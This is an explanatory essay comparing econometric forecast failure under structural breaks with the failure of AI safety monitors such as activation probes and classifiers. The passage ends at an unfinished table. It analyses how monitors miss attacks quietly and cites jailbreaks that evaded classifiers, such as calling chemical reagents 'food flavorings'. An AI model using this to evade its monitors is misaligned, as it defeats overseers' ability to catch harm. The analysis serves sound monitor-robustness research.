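# Structural breaks, forecast failure and the failure of AI monitors

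## What is forecast failure, and what does an AI monitor have in common with a forecast?

Forecast failure is the term econometricians, who fit statistical models to economic data, use for forecasts that turn out markedly worse than a model's past record led its users to expect. Since the 1990s, David Hendry, Michael Clements and Jennifer Castle have worked out which changes in the world cause such failures and which do little harm. Developers of AI systems now face a similar problem with learned monitors, which score the inputs, outputs or internal states of a large language model (a system that generates text, such as Claude or Gemini) so that someone can act on the score. Developers fit a monitor to past data and then rely on it for new data, as econometricians do with a forecasting model. If the two problems have the same structure, the economists' account may predict when monitors fail,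 and some of the economists' remedies may also work for monitors.

### UK growth in 2008

A forecast states, at a known date, what value some quantity will take later. A forecasting model produces it from a formula with parameters estimated from past data. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) tried a range of such models on UK GDP growth. One of the simplest was an autoregression, which sets this quarter's annual growth rate equal to a constant plus a weighted sum of earlier rates. They estimated it on the 200 quarters from the start of 1958 to the end of 2007.

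Within those two hundred quarters, a residual is the gap between actual growth and the formula's value. Estimation picks the parameters that keep the residuals small, so small residuals are weak evidence that the formula will forecast well. In an interview with Ericsson (2016), *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*, Hendry gives an example from his student days. In 1964 he fitted a model of consumer spending and "forecast" the last year of the same data, and the result came close. But his real forecasts, for the first two quarters of 1968, failed badly.

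Two of the growth models that had fitted the past most closely forecast poorly in the financial crisis. UK GDP fell by 6.3% from peak to trough, according to the ONS, the UK's statistics office, and took more than five years to recover. Castle and colleagues forecast one quarter ahead from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011, so each forecast could use the previous quarter's growth figure. Even so, the autoregression's forecasts of annual growth were too high by 1.1 percentage points on average, and its root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared miss) was 1.6 points. A larger model that added inflation and interest rates did worse. Its forecasts were too high by 1.2 points on average, and its root-mean-square error was 2.0 points.

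Castle and Hendry's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, an Economics Observatory article for a general audience, uses the term "forecast failure" only for outcomes that lie far from the forecast relative to its standard error. Forecasters usually publish an interval of about two standard errors on either side of the forecast, which should contain the outcome 95% of the time. A model that regularly makes large errors does not fail in this sense if its intervals are wide enough to reflect them.

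The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces the data, and any model only approximates it. A researcher who runs a simulation has to write this process down, but nobody observes it in an economy. A structural break is a change in the process that makes a model's fitted parameters wrong. A single upheaval can make one model fail but not another, as happened with unemployment forecasts in the same recession. Output fell by about 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, a small response by past standards. A model that tied unemployment to output growth therefore forecast a large rise that didn't happen. Unemployment's relationship to the gap between the real interest rate and the growth rate had held fairly steadily for 150 years, and models built on it forecast unemployment without difficulty.

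### Two pairs of assumptions

The older theory of forecasting rested on two often unstated assumptions, that the model represents the economy well and that the economy's structure will stay much the same over the forecast period. If both hold, the best strategy is to use the model that best fits the past, and forecast failure should not happen.

Forecast failure happens often, and in two books of the late 1990s Clements and Hendry replaced the old pair of assumptions about forecasting with a weaker pair. They assumed that models are simplifications, wrong in many ways, and that economies evolve and occasionally shift abruptly. Under these assumptions, fitting past data best does not guarantee good forecasts. A cruder model that adapts quickly may forecast better than a careful one. Castle and colleagues found this for UK growth when they compared their best-fitting models with some deliberately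 simple ones.

A wrong model does less harm to forecasts than a change in the world it describes. In a stable world, a wrong model tends to forecast about as well as it fitted past data, so its users get roughly the accuracy they were led to expect. Hendry distinguishes nine sources of forecast error, of which a shift in the mean causes most of the systematic error.

### Four kinds of monitor

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens, and its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations, for each token. An activation probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes these numbers as input. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran labelled prompts through the model, recorded the activations at a middle layer, and fitted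 the probe to tell attack requests from harmless prompts. The simplest version multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights and averages the results over the prompt. This takes very little extra compute because the language model has already computed the activations. Google has since put probes of this kind into versions of Gemini that the public uses.

A text safety classifier works from the text of the prompt, the response or both. It is often itself a language model, so it takes more compute to run than a probe. Developers combine the two, as in the system that Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes. There, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger stage that uses a text classifier and a probe together. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *Do Activation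 Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) points out that a developer can move a text classifier from one language model to another fairly easily, while a probe depends on the internal geometry of the model version it was trained on.

Reward models score the quality of a response to a prompt. Developers use the scores to train a language model, or to pick the best of several candidate answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, give the standard training objective for data in which a judge preferred one response to another. For each pair it minimises

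−log σ(*R*(preferred) − *R*(rejected)),

where *R* is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning on its own, unlike a forecast of 3% growth.

The anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. Its designer collects trusted data on which the language model behaves normally, and the detector flags inputs that differ too much from that data. One version in Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, computes the mean and covariance of the model's activations on trusted data and scores each new input by its distance from that mean. To test such detectors, the researchers trained language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned a character like "Alice" and to follow a faulty rule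 when it mentioned one like "Bob". Some detectors, fitted on Alice prompts alone, identified the Bob prompts well, but none worked across all models and tasks. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure how well the trusted examples account for the model's output. Both methods define normal behaviour by the trusted data, so the definition is fixed when the designer collects that data.

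### From a score to an alarm

Probes, text classifiers and anomaly detectors usually need a threshold, the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) use a common method: they choose a maximum false alarm rate, say 1%, score a collection of harmless prompts, and set the threshold so that only 1% of those prompts score above it. Invented counts for 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts illustrate the effects of this choice.

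| Monitor's score | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 90 | 30 |
| Below 0.5 | 900 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 |

With the threshold at 0.9, the monitor flags 10 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, a false-positive rate of 1%, and 60 of the 100 harmful ones, a detection rate of 60%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 raises the detection rate to 90% and the false-positive rate to 10%. How much the extra false positives matter depends on the traffic. A service that receives a million harmless prompts and a thousand harmful ones would get 10,000 false alarms with the threshold at 0.9 and 100,000 with it at 0.5.

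The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For the counts in the table, the AUC is about 0.93 if ties within a band count as half. That is high, but the monitor still misses four attacks in ten at the 1% setting. Tehabsim and colleagues found the same mismatch in real detectors, some of which had a high AUC but caught few attacks of a given type. So a monitor can fail in at least two separate ways. It can rank cases poorly, or its threshold can be in the wrong place among the scores.

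### What monitors share with forecasts

In both forecast failure and monitor failure, someone fits a formula to past data, freezes it, and keeps using it after the world has changed. Economic forecasters do this too often. For years after 2008, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts, kept predicting that productivity growth would return to its old rate. In the Economics Observatory article, Castle and Hendry describe such models as kept past their use-by date.

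Monitors stay frozen by design, while the traffic or the underlying language model changes. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts generalised poorly to long ones. Duan studied probes left unchanged after a developer fine-tunes or compresses the language model. The comparison with economic forecasts is an inference from this shared structure, not an aim of either work. It suggests that a monitor fails, in the econometric sense, when its error rates in use are markedly worse than those its developer measured beforehand. By this definition, a detector that catches 60% of attacks both in testing and in use is weak but has not failed.

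The most awkward limit to the likeness is that the true outcomes can become known too late for a monitor to use them. A GDP forecaster can calculate a rough forecast error within weeks. The official release of July 2011, for example, covered the quarter that had ended in June, though statisticians revise such first figures. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) followed a simulated classifier, built to predict who would seek mental-health treatment, as its precision (the share of its positive predictions that were right) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. A check against true outcomes raised the alarm soon after the decline began if those outcomes were known at once, but with a delay of one month it raised no alarm within the simulated period of about five weeks.

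Some of the outcomes needed to check a monitor never become known. Where people review only the flagged cases, a monitor that raises no alarm produces no labels, so nobody can confirm that the unflagged traffic was harmless, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) notes of safety classifiers. Deception is even harder to label. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest even for a first evaluation. False alarms are easier to measure than missed attacks, because harmless prompts are easy to store and score again. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to its target after a model update. Harmless prompts can't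 be used to measure how many attacks the monitor now misses. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) offers a way to detect deterioration without labels, but its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

Monitors also differ from forecasts in their output. If a model forecasts growth of 2% and the economy shrinks by 4%, the error has a size and a direction, and a run of such errors shows how far the forecasts have drifted. A monitor's verdict is usually a yes or a no, which is either right or wrong. When the verdict depends on whether a score passes a threshold, scores can drift a long way without changing any verdict if they stay on the same side, while a small drift in scores near the threshold can change many. An operator who keeps the scores can see them move, but can't calculate their errors without true scores to compare them with. Reward models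 are a partial exception because developers use their scores directly or compare them across candidates, though for models trained on preferences, only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Finally, the thing monitored may react, a problem economists know well. Hendry's forecasts for 1968 failed because the finance minister threatened to raise a sales tax unless consumers spent less. Consumers responded by spending more, and when the tax did go up, their spending fell. But they were reacting to a policy, not to Hendry's model. *Performative Prediction* (2020) deals with cases where the prediction itself changes the outcome. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which affects the chance of default. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes such effects as fundamental to economics too, so on this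 point monitors and forecasts differ in degree.

Deploying a monitor can greatly change the data it receives, because some of the people it watches are trying to defeat it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats adversarial attacks as one case of a model's deployment changing its data. When Anthropic tested its earlier classifiers, attackers got past them by having the language model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", or by scattering a harmful question through code. The break of 2008 was not aimed at anyone's forecasting model, but an attacker can try many disguises against a monitor and keep the one that scores lowest. The data is therefore likely to change exactly where the monitor is weakest.

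## Why do economists blame most forecast failures on shifts in the mean?

The mean squared error of a forecast, the usual measure of accuracy, equals the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors. The bias is the average error, and a biased forecast tends to miss on the same side quarter after quarter. Clements and Hendry examined the possible sources of forecast error and found that most add mainly to the variance. But a location shift, a structural break that moves the mean of the outcome away from the mean the model implies, adds to the bias, and the bias lasts until somebody changes the model. This is their main reason for blaming location shifts for most forecast failures. There is good evidence that location shifts do great harm, but weaker evidence that they cause most failures.

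### The list of sources

*Economic Forecasting* (Hendry and Clements, 2001) lists nine sources of forecast error. *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts* (Clements and Hendry, 2010) reduces them to seven: location shifts, slope changes, mis-specified deterministic terms, mis-specified dynamics, measurement error, estimation error and unpredictable shocks. Deterministic terms are the parts of a formula, such as its constant or a straight-line trend, that involve no fluctuating variable. Dynamics are the terms through which past values affect the present. A slope change, which econometricians call a stochastic break, alters how strongly the outcome responds to its predictors.

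Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, derives a list of this kind by moving from the outcome to the published forecast in small steps. The first gap, between the outcome and the best possible prediction, is an unpredictable shock. The second is between that prediction and the best one the forecaster's limited information allows, and the third is between that and the best one under the relationships that held before the break. Further steps bring in the fitted formula, the imperfect data and the estimated parameters. The gaps add up exactly to the forecast error, though Hendry points out that other steps would divide the same error differently. Hendry's earlier paper, *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (2000), gives a version that does not depend on any particular forecasting model.

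### Two breaks in one equation

A single equation, a simplified version of one that Castle and colleagues use, is enough to show why location shifts stand out:

*y* = θ₀ + β(*z* − κ) + ε.

Here *y* is the outcome, *z* is a predictor whose value the forecaster already knows, κ is the mean of *z*, and ε is a shock with a mean of zero. Because *z* − κ averages zero, θ₀ is the mean of *y*. The slope β is how much *y* changes when *z* rises by one unit.

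Suppose that θ₀ = 2, β = 0.5 and κ = 1, and that *z* and ε are independent, each with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows these values predicts 2 + 0.5(*z* − 1). As long as nothing changes, the forecast error is ε, so the forecast is unbiased and has a mean squared error of 1.

Now θ₀ moves to 4 and the forecaster doesn't notice. The outcome becomes 4 + 0.5(*z* − 1) + ε, so the forecast error is 2 + ε. The bias is 2, and the mean squared error is 2² + 1 = 5.

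If θ₀ stays at 2 and the slope doubles from 0.5 to 1, the error is 0.5(*z* − 1) + ε. Its average is zero because the mean of *z* is 1. Its variance is 0.5² × 1 + 1, so the mean squared error is 1.25. Doubling the response of *y* to its only predictor therefore adds 0.25 to the mean squared error, compared with 4 for the location shift.

The location shift is also easier to notice than the slope change. If *z* and ε follow normal distributions, a 95% interval extends about 2 units on either side of the forecast. After the location shift, about half of the outcomes fall outside it, nearly all above. After the slope change, about 8% fall outside instead of 5%, and a forecaster with quarterly data could need many years to tell those two rates apart. Hendry and Clements report that Hendry found the same contrast in simulations of larger models. Standard tests easily detected shifts in long-run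 means, but often missed changes in dynamics and in speeds of adjustment that left those means unchanged.

### When a slope change is a location shift

Whether the slope change is harmless depends on what stays fixed when the slope changes. Multiplying out the equation gives the same relationship in levels form, *y* = 1.5 + 0.5*z* + ε. If the slope doubles and the constant stays at 1.5, the mean of *y* rises from 2 to 2.5, because *z* averages 1. The forecast is then too low by 0.5 on average, and the mean squared error is 1.5.

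In general, this bias equals the change in the slope times the mean of *z*. If *z* averaged 10 instead of 1, the same doubling would move the mean of *y* by 5. So when *z* has a non-zero mean, a change in the slope is also a location shift, unless the constant changes by exactly enough to offset it. The centred equation builds in that offset by treating θ₀ as a separate quantity that stays at 2. Clements and Hendry state that a change in the coefficient of an autoregression causes no bias if the series has a mean of zero. Most economic series have non-zero means, and so do most growth rates.

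A shift in the mean of the predictor can be harmless too. Suppose that *z* starts to average 3 instead of 1 while *y* = 1.5 + 0.5*z* + ε continues to hold. The mean of *y* rises from 2 to 3. But the forecaster puts the new values of *z* into the formula, so the mean that the model implies rises by the same amount, and the forecast error is still ε.

The mean of the predictor *z* might instead rise to 3 while *y* still averages 2. Castle and colleagues write that the forecasts stay unbiased as long as θ₀ stays the same, even if every β and κ changes. That is true only if the forecaster updates κ to the new mean of *z*. A forecaster who keeps the old κ of 1 will forecast 3 on average, which is 1 too high.

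| What changes | Average of outcome minus forecast | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of *y* rises from 2 to 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Slope doubles, mean of *y* stays at 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Slope doubles, constant stays at 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Mean of *z* rises to 3, equation holds | 0 | 1 |
| Mean of *z* rises to 3, mean of *y* stays at 2 | −1 | 2 |

### The other five sources

A modeller can mis-specify a deterministic term by overlooking an old location shift. Suppose θ₀ moved from 2 to 4 halfway through the past data, and the modeller fitted a single constant of 3. Every later forecast is then too low by 1 on average. Clements and Hendry count this among the sources of systematic bias, though they expect careful testing to find it, since the evidence is already in the sample. The bias need not amount to forecast failure, because the fitted constant was also wrong by 1 throughout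 the past. The average squared residual was therefore 2, the same as the mean squared error of the new forecasts.

Mis-specified dynamics usually cause less forecast failure than shifts in the mean. For example, a modeller might predict growth from last quarter's growth alone when growth two quarters ago also matters. If the missing term averages zero, leaving it out makes the errors larger but doesn't bias them in one direction, and the errors were already that large in the data used to fit the model.

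Measurement error matters most at the forecast origin, the last date for which the forecaster has data. If the first official figure for *z* at that date is too high by 1, the forecast of *y* is too high by 0.5. Errors that are too high as often as too low only add variance. But a wrong figure at the origin has the same effect on that forecast as a location shift, as Castle and colleagues note, and the forecaster can't tell at the time which has occurred. If *z* is overstated by the same amount throughout its history, the forecast isn't affected, because the fitted constant absorbs the error.

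Estimation error arises because forecasters must estimate θ₀ and β from a limited sample. With 100 quarters of data and only these two parameters, it raises the mean squared error from 1 to about 1.02. The estimates can also be biased, which may or may not bias the forecasts.

The remaining source of error is the unpredictable shock. Even a forecaster who knew the equation perfectly would have a mean squared error of 1, the variance of ε, and shocks accumulate in forecasts made several quarters ahead. A change in the variance of the shocks is listed separately in the list of nine sources but not in the list of seven. Hendry and Clements thought that only large disturbances of this kind would produce systematic failure. They ranked location shifts as the most harmful source, followed by those that can resemble a location shift, such as a wrong trend or a bad figure at the forecast origin.

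### Why a missing variable is not enough

In the running example, leaving out *z* does not make the forecasts less accurate than the model's fit to past data, although critics often blame forecast failures on something the model left out. A forecaster who doesn't know about *z* would predict 2 every quarter. The error would be 0.5(*z* − 1) + ε, with a mean squared error of 1.25. This is worse than the 1 achieved with *z*, but it equals the variance of the residuals in the past data.

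The argument holds for any number of missing variables as long as the world is stable. The fitted constant absorbs their average effect, so the model misses only their fluctuations around that average. Dropping a variable can even help, according to Castle and colleagues, if its true effect is so close to zero that estimating it would add more noise than it removes. They allow some exceptions. Omissions can leave residuals that are correlated from one quarter to the next, which can make the calculated standard errors too small, so that ordinary misses look like failures. A model with no constant will also give biased forecasts if the outcome's mean isn't zero.

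Omitting a variable causes forecast failure when that variable's mean shifts. If *z* starts to average 3 while the equation stays the same, the mean of *y* rises to 3, but a forecaster who ignores *z* still predicts 2. Those forecasts are now too low by 1 on average, and their mean squared error is 2.25. The forecasts of someone who includes *z* get no worse.

Including the right variable protects a forecast only if the variable's value is known in time. Hendry's example is the oil crisis of the mid-1970s. Models without oil prices would have forecast inflation badly, and so would models with them, unless they could also forecast the crisis. The difference would have appeared afterwards, when the inflation equation with oil prices still fitted and only the equation for oil prices had broken. Adding a model of oil supply would only have moved the unforeseen jump from oil prices to oil supply.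 But if a variable affects the outcome with a delay, the forecaster sees it jump before the outcome changes, and the forecast doesn't fail.

### Models that return to the old mean

Many standard economic models use equilibrium correction, which makes the forecast errors from location shifts worse. These models forecast the change in a variable partly from its distance to a long-run level, assuming that the gap will close.

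In an invented example, a model of unemployment has a long-run mean of 5%, and a fifth of any gap between the rate and the mean closes each quarter. The true mean then rises to 8%, but the model still uses 5%. In the first quarter after the break, unemployment rises from 5% by a fifth of the three-point gap, or 0.6 points, while the model forecasts no change. In the next quarter it rises from 5.6% by another 0.48 points, while the model forecasts a fall of 0.12, so the error is again 0.6 points. Once unemployment has settled at 8%, the model forecasts a fall of 0.6 points every quarter, but the rate stays at 8%.

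Clements and Hendry derive this error for models with many variables. It equals the speed of adjustment times the shift in the long-run mean, and it stays the same as more quarters pass. While the variable is moving to its new level, the forecasts also predict movement in the wrong direction. Hendry and Clements describe forecasts of a decline just as the data jump up.

Castle and colleagues include ordinary regressions and vector autoregressions (systems in which several variables depend on one another's past values) in the same class as equilibrium-correction models, so the problem affects them too. They also show that a forecaster who had found the exact data-generating process before the break would suffer the same bias as one with a cruder equilibrium-correction model. Re-estimating the parameters each quarter helps only slowly, because ten quarters of data at the new mean have little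 weight against two hundred at the old one. Faster remedies, such as adding recent errors back to the forecast, have other drawbacks.

### How much of forecast failure is due to location shifts?

Hendry and Clements base their ranking on theory, simulations and empirical evidence, not on a count of past failures by cause. In the abstract of his earlier paper, Hendry makes the more modest claim that deterministic shifts are "a major cause" of systematic failure. The results of forecasting competitions fit the account, because methods that adapt quickly to a new level tend to do well. But Hendry and Clements acknowledge that these results could have other explanations.

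Part of the claim is also true by definition. Clements and Hendry assume that the modeller has dealt correctly with all earlier shifts, so they take a non-zero average error to imply a new location shift. In their discussion of breaks near the forecast origin, they also reserve the term "forecast failure" for systematic large errors. Together, these choices almost inevitably make location shifts the main cause of failure. If failure also includes unexpectedly large errors with no consistent sign, the claim needs evidence from actual forecasts.

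Some of that evidence supports the explanation. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, examines US inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by a survey of professional forecasters. Both underpredicted inflation through the 1970s, then overpredicted it for two decades after 1980. A location shift produces long runs of errors in one direction when a model keeps its old mean. A conventional test over the whole period detected no problem because the two runs cancelled out. The evidence from the UK growth forecasts for 2008 to 2011 is more mixed. The autoregression's bias of 1.1 percentage points accounted for roughly half of its mean squared error. The rest was scatter, some of which would have occurred without a crisis.

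The best-known contrary evidence is Stock and Watson's *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1994). They took 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993 and fitted 5,700 equations, each predicting one series from six past values of itself and six of another. One test for drifting coefficients rejected stability in more than 70% of these equations. The 1996 journal version also reports substantial instability in a significant fraction of the models. A lasting shift in the constant should push the running total of a model's errors away from zero, but tests based on that total rejected stability far less often. Stock and Watson concluded from the single-series models that shifts in the constant were not a major feature of the data.

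This counts against Clements and Hendry, but less than it first appears to. Stock and Watson had converted most of their series into changes or growth rates. If a series jumps from 2 to 4 and stays there, its changes are a single 2 followed by zeros, so Stock and Watson's tests could find lasting shifts in growth rates but would mostly miss shifts in levels. Tests for a change in the mean can also miss large shifts. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report simulations in which one common test became less likely to detect a shift as the shift grew, until the test almost never detected it. Tests on running totals of errors can have the same fault, because they compare the shift with an estimate of ordinary noise, and a large shift inflates that estimate.

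Stock and Watson then asked whether models that adapt to change would have forecast better from 1979 onwards, and found that they mostly would not. In 57% of the pairs, the most accurate of sixteen models was one with fixed coefficients or one re-estimated each month on all past data, though the fixed models occasionally failed very badly. Two-variable models with drifting coefficients won in only 10%, usually by small margins. These models let every coefficient drift, so their forecasts became noisier as they followed slope changes, which by Clements and Hendry's own algebra often do little harm. This helps explain why they gained so little even though breaks are common. The results are therefore better evidence of the drawbacks of modelling every break than of which breaks cause forecast failures.

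Changes in variance are a more serious rival explanation. Rossi gives examples in which a model's accuracy changes while its slope stays constant, and others in which the slope changes but the accuracy doesn't. Both can happen to the forecaster who ignores *z* and always predicts 2, whose mean squared error starts at 1.25. If the variance of *z* rises from 1 to 4, that error rises to 2 with no change in the equation. If the slope doubles while the variance of *z* falls to a quarter, the error stays at 1.25. Every variable in Rossi's corresponding examples has a mean of zero, so none of them involves a location shift. They show that changes in variance alone can make a forecast less accurate, but not how often this happens.

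A large enough change in variance can raise the mean squared error, the usual measure of forecast accuracy, as much as a location shift does. In the running example, raising the variance of ε from 1 to 5 gives a mean squared error of 5, the same as moving the mean of *y* from 2 to 4. Almost four in ten outcomes would then fall outside the old 95% interval, some above and some below. A forecaster could widen the interval but could not centre the forecast better. There is therefore a strong case for blaming location shifts when errors keep the same sign, but that case is unproven for forecast failures in general.

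Rossi also stresses unstable predictors. Rossi's earlier survey, *Advances in Forecasting under Instability* (2013), found that several predictors have substantial predictive content, but "only sporadically". For instance, the gap between British and US interest rates helped to forecast the pound-dollar exchange rate in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. In the taxonomy this is a slope change, and its effect was small. Rossi reports that over the whole period the mean squared error was 0.0249 for the interest-rate forecasts and 0.0245 for a forecast of no change. A predictor that never explained much can lose all its value without causing a forecast failure.

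Forecasts can also fail without a structural break. Raffaella Giacomini and Rossi found that overfitting and estimation uncertainty can make forecasts much worse than past fit. If a model with 40 coefficients is fitted to 100 quarters of data from a stable economy where the shocks have a variance of 1, the average squared residual is about 0.6, but the mean squared error of new forecasts is about 1.7. Hendry and Clements reply that the model-selection methods they studied did not overfit much, but this doesn't show that other forecasters avoid overfitting.

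Whether a break is a shift in the mean or the variance also depends on what is being forecast. Banks use models of volatility, the size of price swings, and the popular ones return to a long-run variance much as the unemployment model returns to 5%. Clements and Hendry point out that these models can fail systematically in the same way. When many US economic series became much less volatile in the mid-1980s, the change was a location shift for anyone forecasting volatility, but a change in variance for anyone forecasting growth, whose forecasts stayed unbiased.

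## What is a shift in the mean when the forecaster is a classifier?

For a monitor, the outcome is whether a case is harmful, so the mean is the share of cases that are harmful. Taken literally, a location shift is a change in that share, but a monitor with a threshold doesn't forecast the share. Its error rates depend on where the scores of harmless and harmful cases lie relative to the threshold, and each group of scores has its own mean. If both means move together, the threshold ends up in the wrong place, and if the gap between them shrinks, the monitor gets worse at ranking harmful cases above harmless ones.

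### When all the scores move together

A linear monitor, such as the simplest kind of activation probe, adds up weighted activations to get the score

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*,

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of learned weights and *b* a constant. If something changes the activations of every case by the same amounts δ, every score moves by *w*·δ. The order of the cases stays the same, and so does the AUC, but the threshold now gives the wrong error rates. This is threshold failure.

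Activations can also move a long way without affecting the scores, because *w*·δ is zero whenever δ is at right angles to *w*. Suppose that *w* has length 1 and the model has 4,096 activations per token. A shift of length 10 in a random direction then typically moves the scores by about 10/√4,096, or 0.16. So the size of a change in the activations is a poor predictor of the damage to a particular probe.

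An invented example shows the effect on the error rates. Harmless scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and harmful scores with a mean of 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 75%. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of 3 and a variance of 2, so the AUC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

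Now suppose every score falls by 1. The detection rate drops to 37% and the false-positive rate to 0.04%, while the AUC stays at 0.983. Lowering the threshold by 1, to 1.326, restores both rates exactly. If every score had risen by 1 instead, the monitor would have caught 95% of harmful cases but flagged 9% of harmless ones.

### When only the harmful scores move

Suppose instead that the harmless scores stay where they are and the mean of the harmful scores falls from 3 to 2, as could happen if attackers learn to disguise their requests. The detection rate is again 37%, but the false-positive rate is still 1% and the AUC falls to Φ(2/√2) = 0.921. To catch 75% of harmful cases again, the operator would have to lower the threshold to 1.326, which would raise the false-positive rate to 9%. This is a ranking failure, since no threshold restores both of the old error rates.

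An operator who sees only the alarms would notice the common shift but probably not a shift in the harmful scores alone. With a million harmless prompts and a thousand harmful ones, the monitor originally raises about 10,750 alarms. After the common shift it raises about 800, though the operator might welcome the drop as a fall in false alarms. After the shift in harmful scores alone it raises about 10,370, a drop of less than 4% that day-to-day variation could easily hide. Testing the monitor on stored harmless prompts wouldn't reveal this shift, because their scores haven't changed.

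Ranking also suffers if the direction that separates harmful from harmless activations rotates away from *w*. With equal spread in all directions, a rotation by an angle θ reduces the gap between the two means along *w* from 3 to 3 cos θ. An angle of 48 degrees reduces it to 2, with the same results as before. After a rotation, though, the activations still contain the information that the old probe misses, so a newly trained probe could recover the AUC of 0.983. Retraining would not help if the gap had shrunk because harmful prompts had become more like harmless ones.

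A rotation can also act mainly as a location shift, just as a change in slope can when the predictors have non-zero means. *An Open-model Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry and Mizon, 2011) simulates the economic version by raising the coefficient on a series' own past from 0.5 to 0.75. The forecasts stayed within their intervals when the outside variables averaged 0, but failed obviously when those variables averaged 5.

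The same algebra applies to a probe. Suppose that harmless activations average 0 along *w* but 10 along some other direction, and that all activations rotate by 6 degrees in the plane of those two directions. The gap between harmful and harmless scores falls only from 3 to 2.98, but every score moves by about 1. The monitor's failure is then almost entirely a threshold failure, although a change of direction caused it.

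### When harm becomes more common

A change in the share of harmful cases does not change either error rate, provided that harmful and harmless cases each look the same as before. At the threshold of 2.326, the monitor still flags 1% of harmless prompts and 75% of harmful ones. But the share of alarms that are true rises when harmful prompts become more common. It is 7% with a thousand harmful prompts for every million harmless ones, and 43% with ten thousand.

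The change does affect a monitor that reports probabilities. If π is the share of prompts that are harmful, Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the odds) for a prompt with score *s* as

3*s* − 4.5 + log(π/(1 − π)).

When harm becomes ten times as common relative to harmless traffic, the last term rises by log 10, or 2.3, and the multiplier of 3 stays the same. A monitor that still used the old constant would underestimate the probability of harm for every prompt. An operator who wants to flag every prompt above a given probability needs to lower the threshold by 2.3/3, or about 0.77. An operator who wants a fixed false-positive rate can keep the same threshold.

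*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* tracks hospital models with two measures, the AUC and calibration, which is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A change in how common the outcome is affects calibration but not the AUC.

When all scores fall by 1, the first two terms of the log-odds formula become 3*s* − 1.5, so only the constant changes. When the harmful mean alone falls to 2, they become 2*s* − 2, so the slope changes too. A location shift in a classifier is therefore a change in the constant of the log-odds, whether caused by the scores or by the frequency of harm.

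For economists, the location shift was the dangerous case. Here, a location shift and a slope change that move the harmful scores by the same amount both cut detection to 37%, but the location shift is easier to see and repair. A monitor needs a gap between the mean harmful and harmless scores, and a slope change can shrink that gap without moving the harmless mean. The economists' ranking of error sources therefore doesn't automatically apply to monitors.

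### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Machine learning researchers usually classify such changes by which part of the data's distribution moves. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) gives the standard names. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, *X*, while the probability of each label, *Y*, given the input stays the same. Label shift is a change in how common each label is. Concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the input, often written *Y*|*X*.

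The case where harm becomes more common is label shift. Both shifts in the scores change the distribution within a class but not the shares of the classes, which *TAFFY* (2026) calls conditional shift. If *X* is the score, they are also concept shifts, because they change the probability of harm at a given score. Both therefore get the same standard names, although a new threshold repairs only one of them.

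Covariate shift most resembles the economic case in which a predictor's mean moves while the equation continues to hold. That shift did not harm the forecast, but covariate shift can harm a monitor. Suppose that questions about computer security grow from almost none to a tenth of all prompts. One prompt in a thousand is harmful, both among security questions and among other prompts, and harmful prompts still score 3 on average. But harmless security questions average 2, compared with 0 for other harmless prompts, because they resemble attacks. The false-positive rate rises to 4.6% and the AUC falls to 0.961, although each prompt gets the same score as before. If the operator raises the threshold to bring false positives back to 1%, detection falls to 38%.

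This is covariate shift if *X* is the full text of a prompt, because the probability of harm given the text hasn't changed. It is concept shift if *X* is only the score, since the topic can't be determined from the score and the probability of harm at a given score has therefore changed. The odds of harm at a score of 2.326 are now less than half what they were.

| What changes | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUC | Detection after resetting false positives to 1% |
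|---|---|---|---|---|
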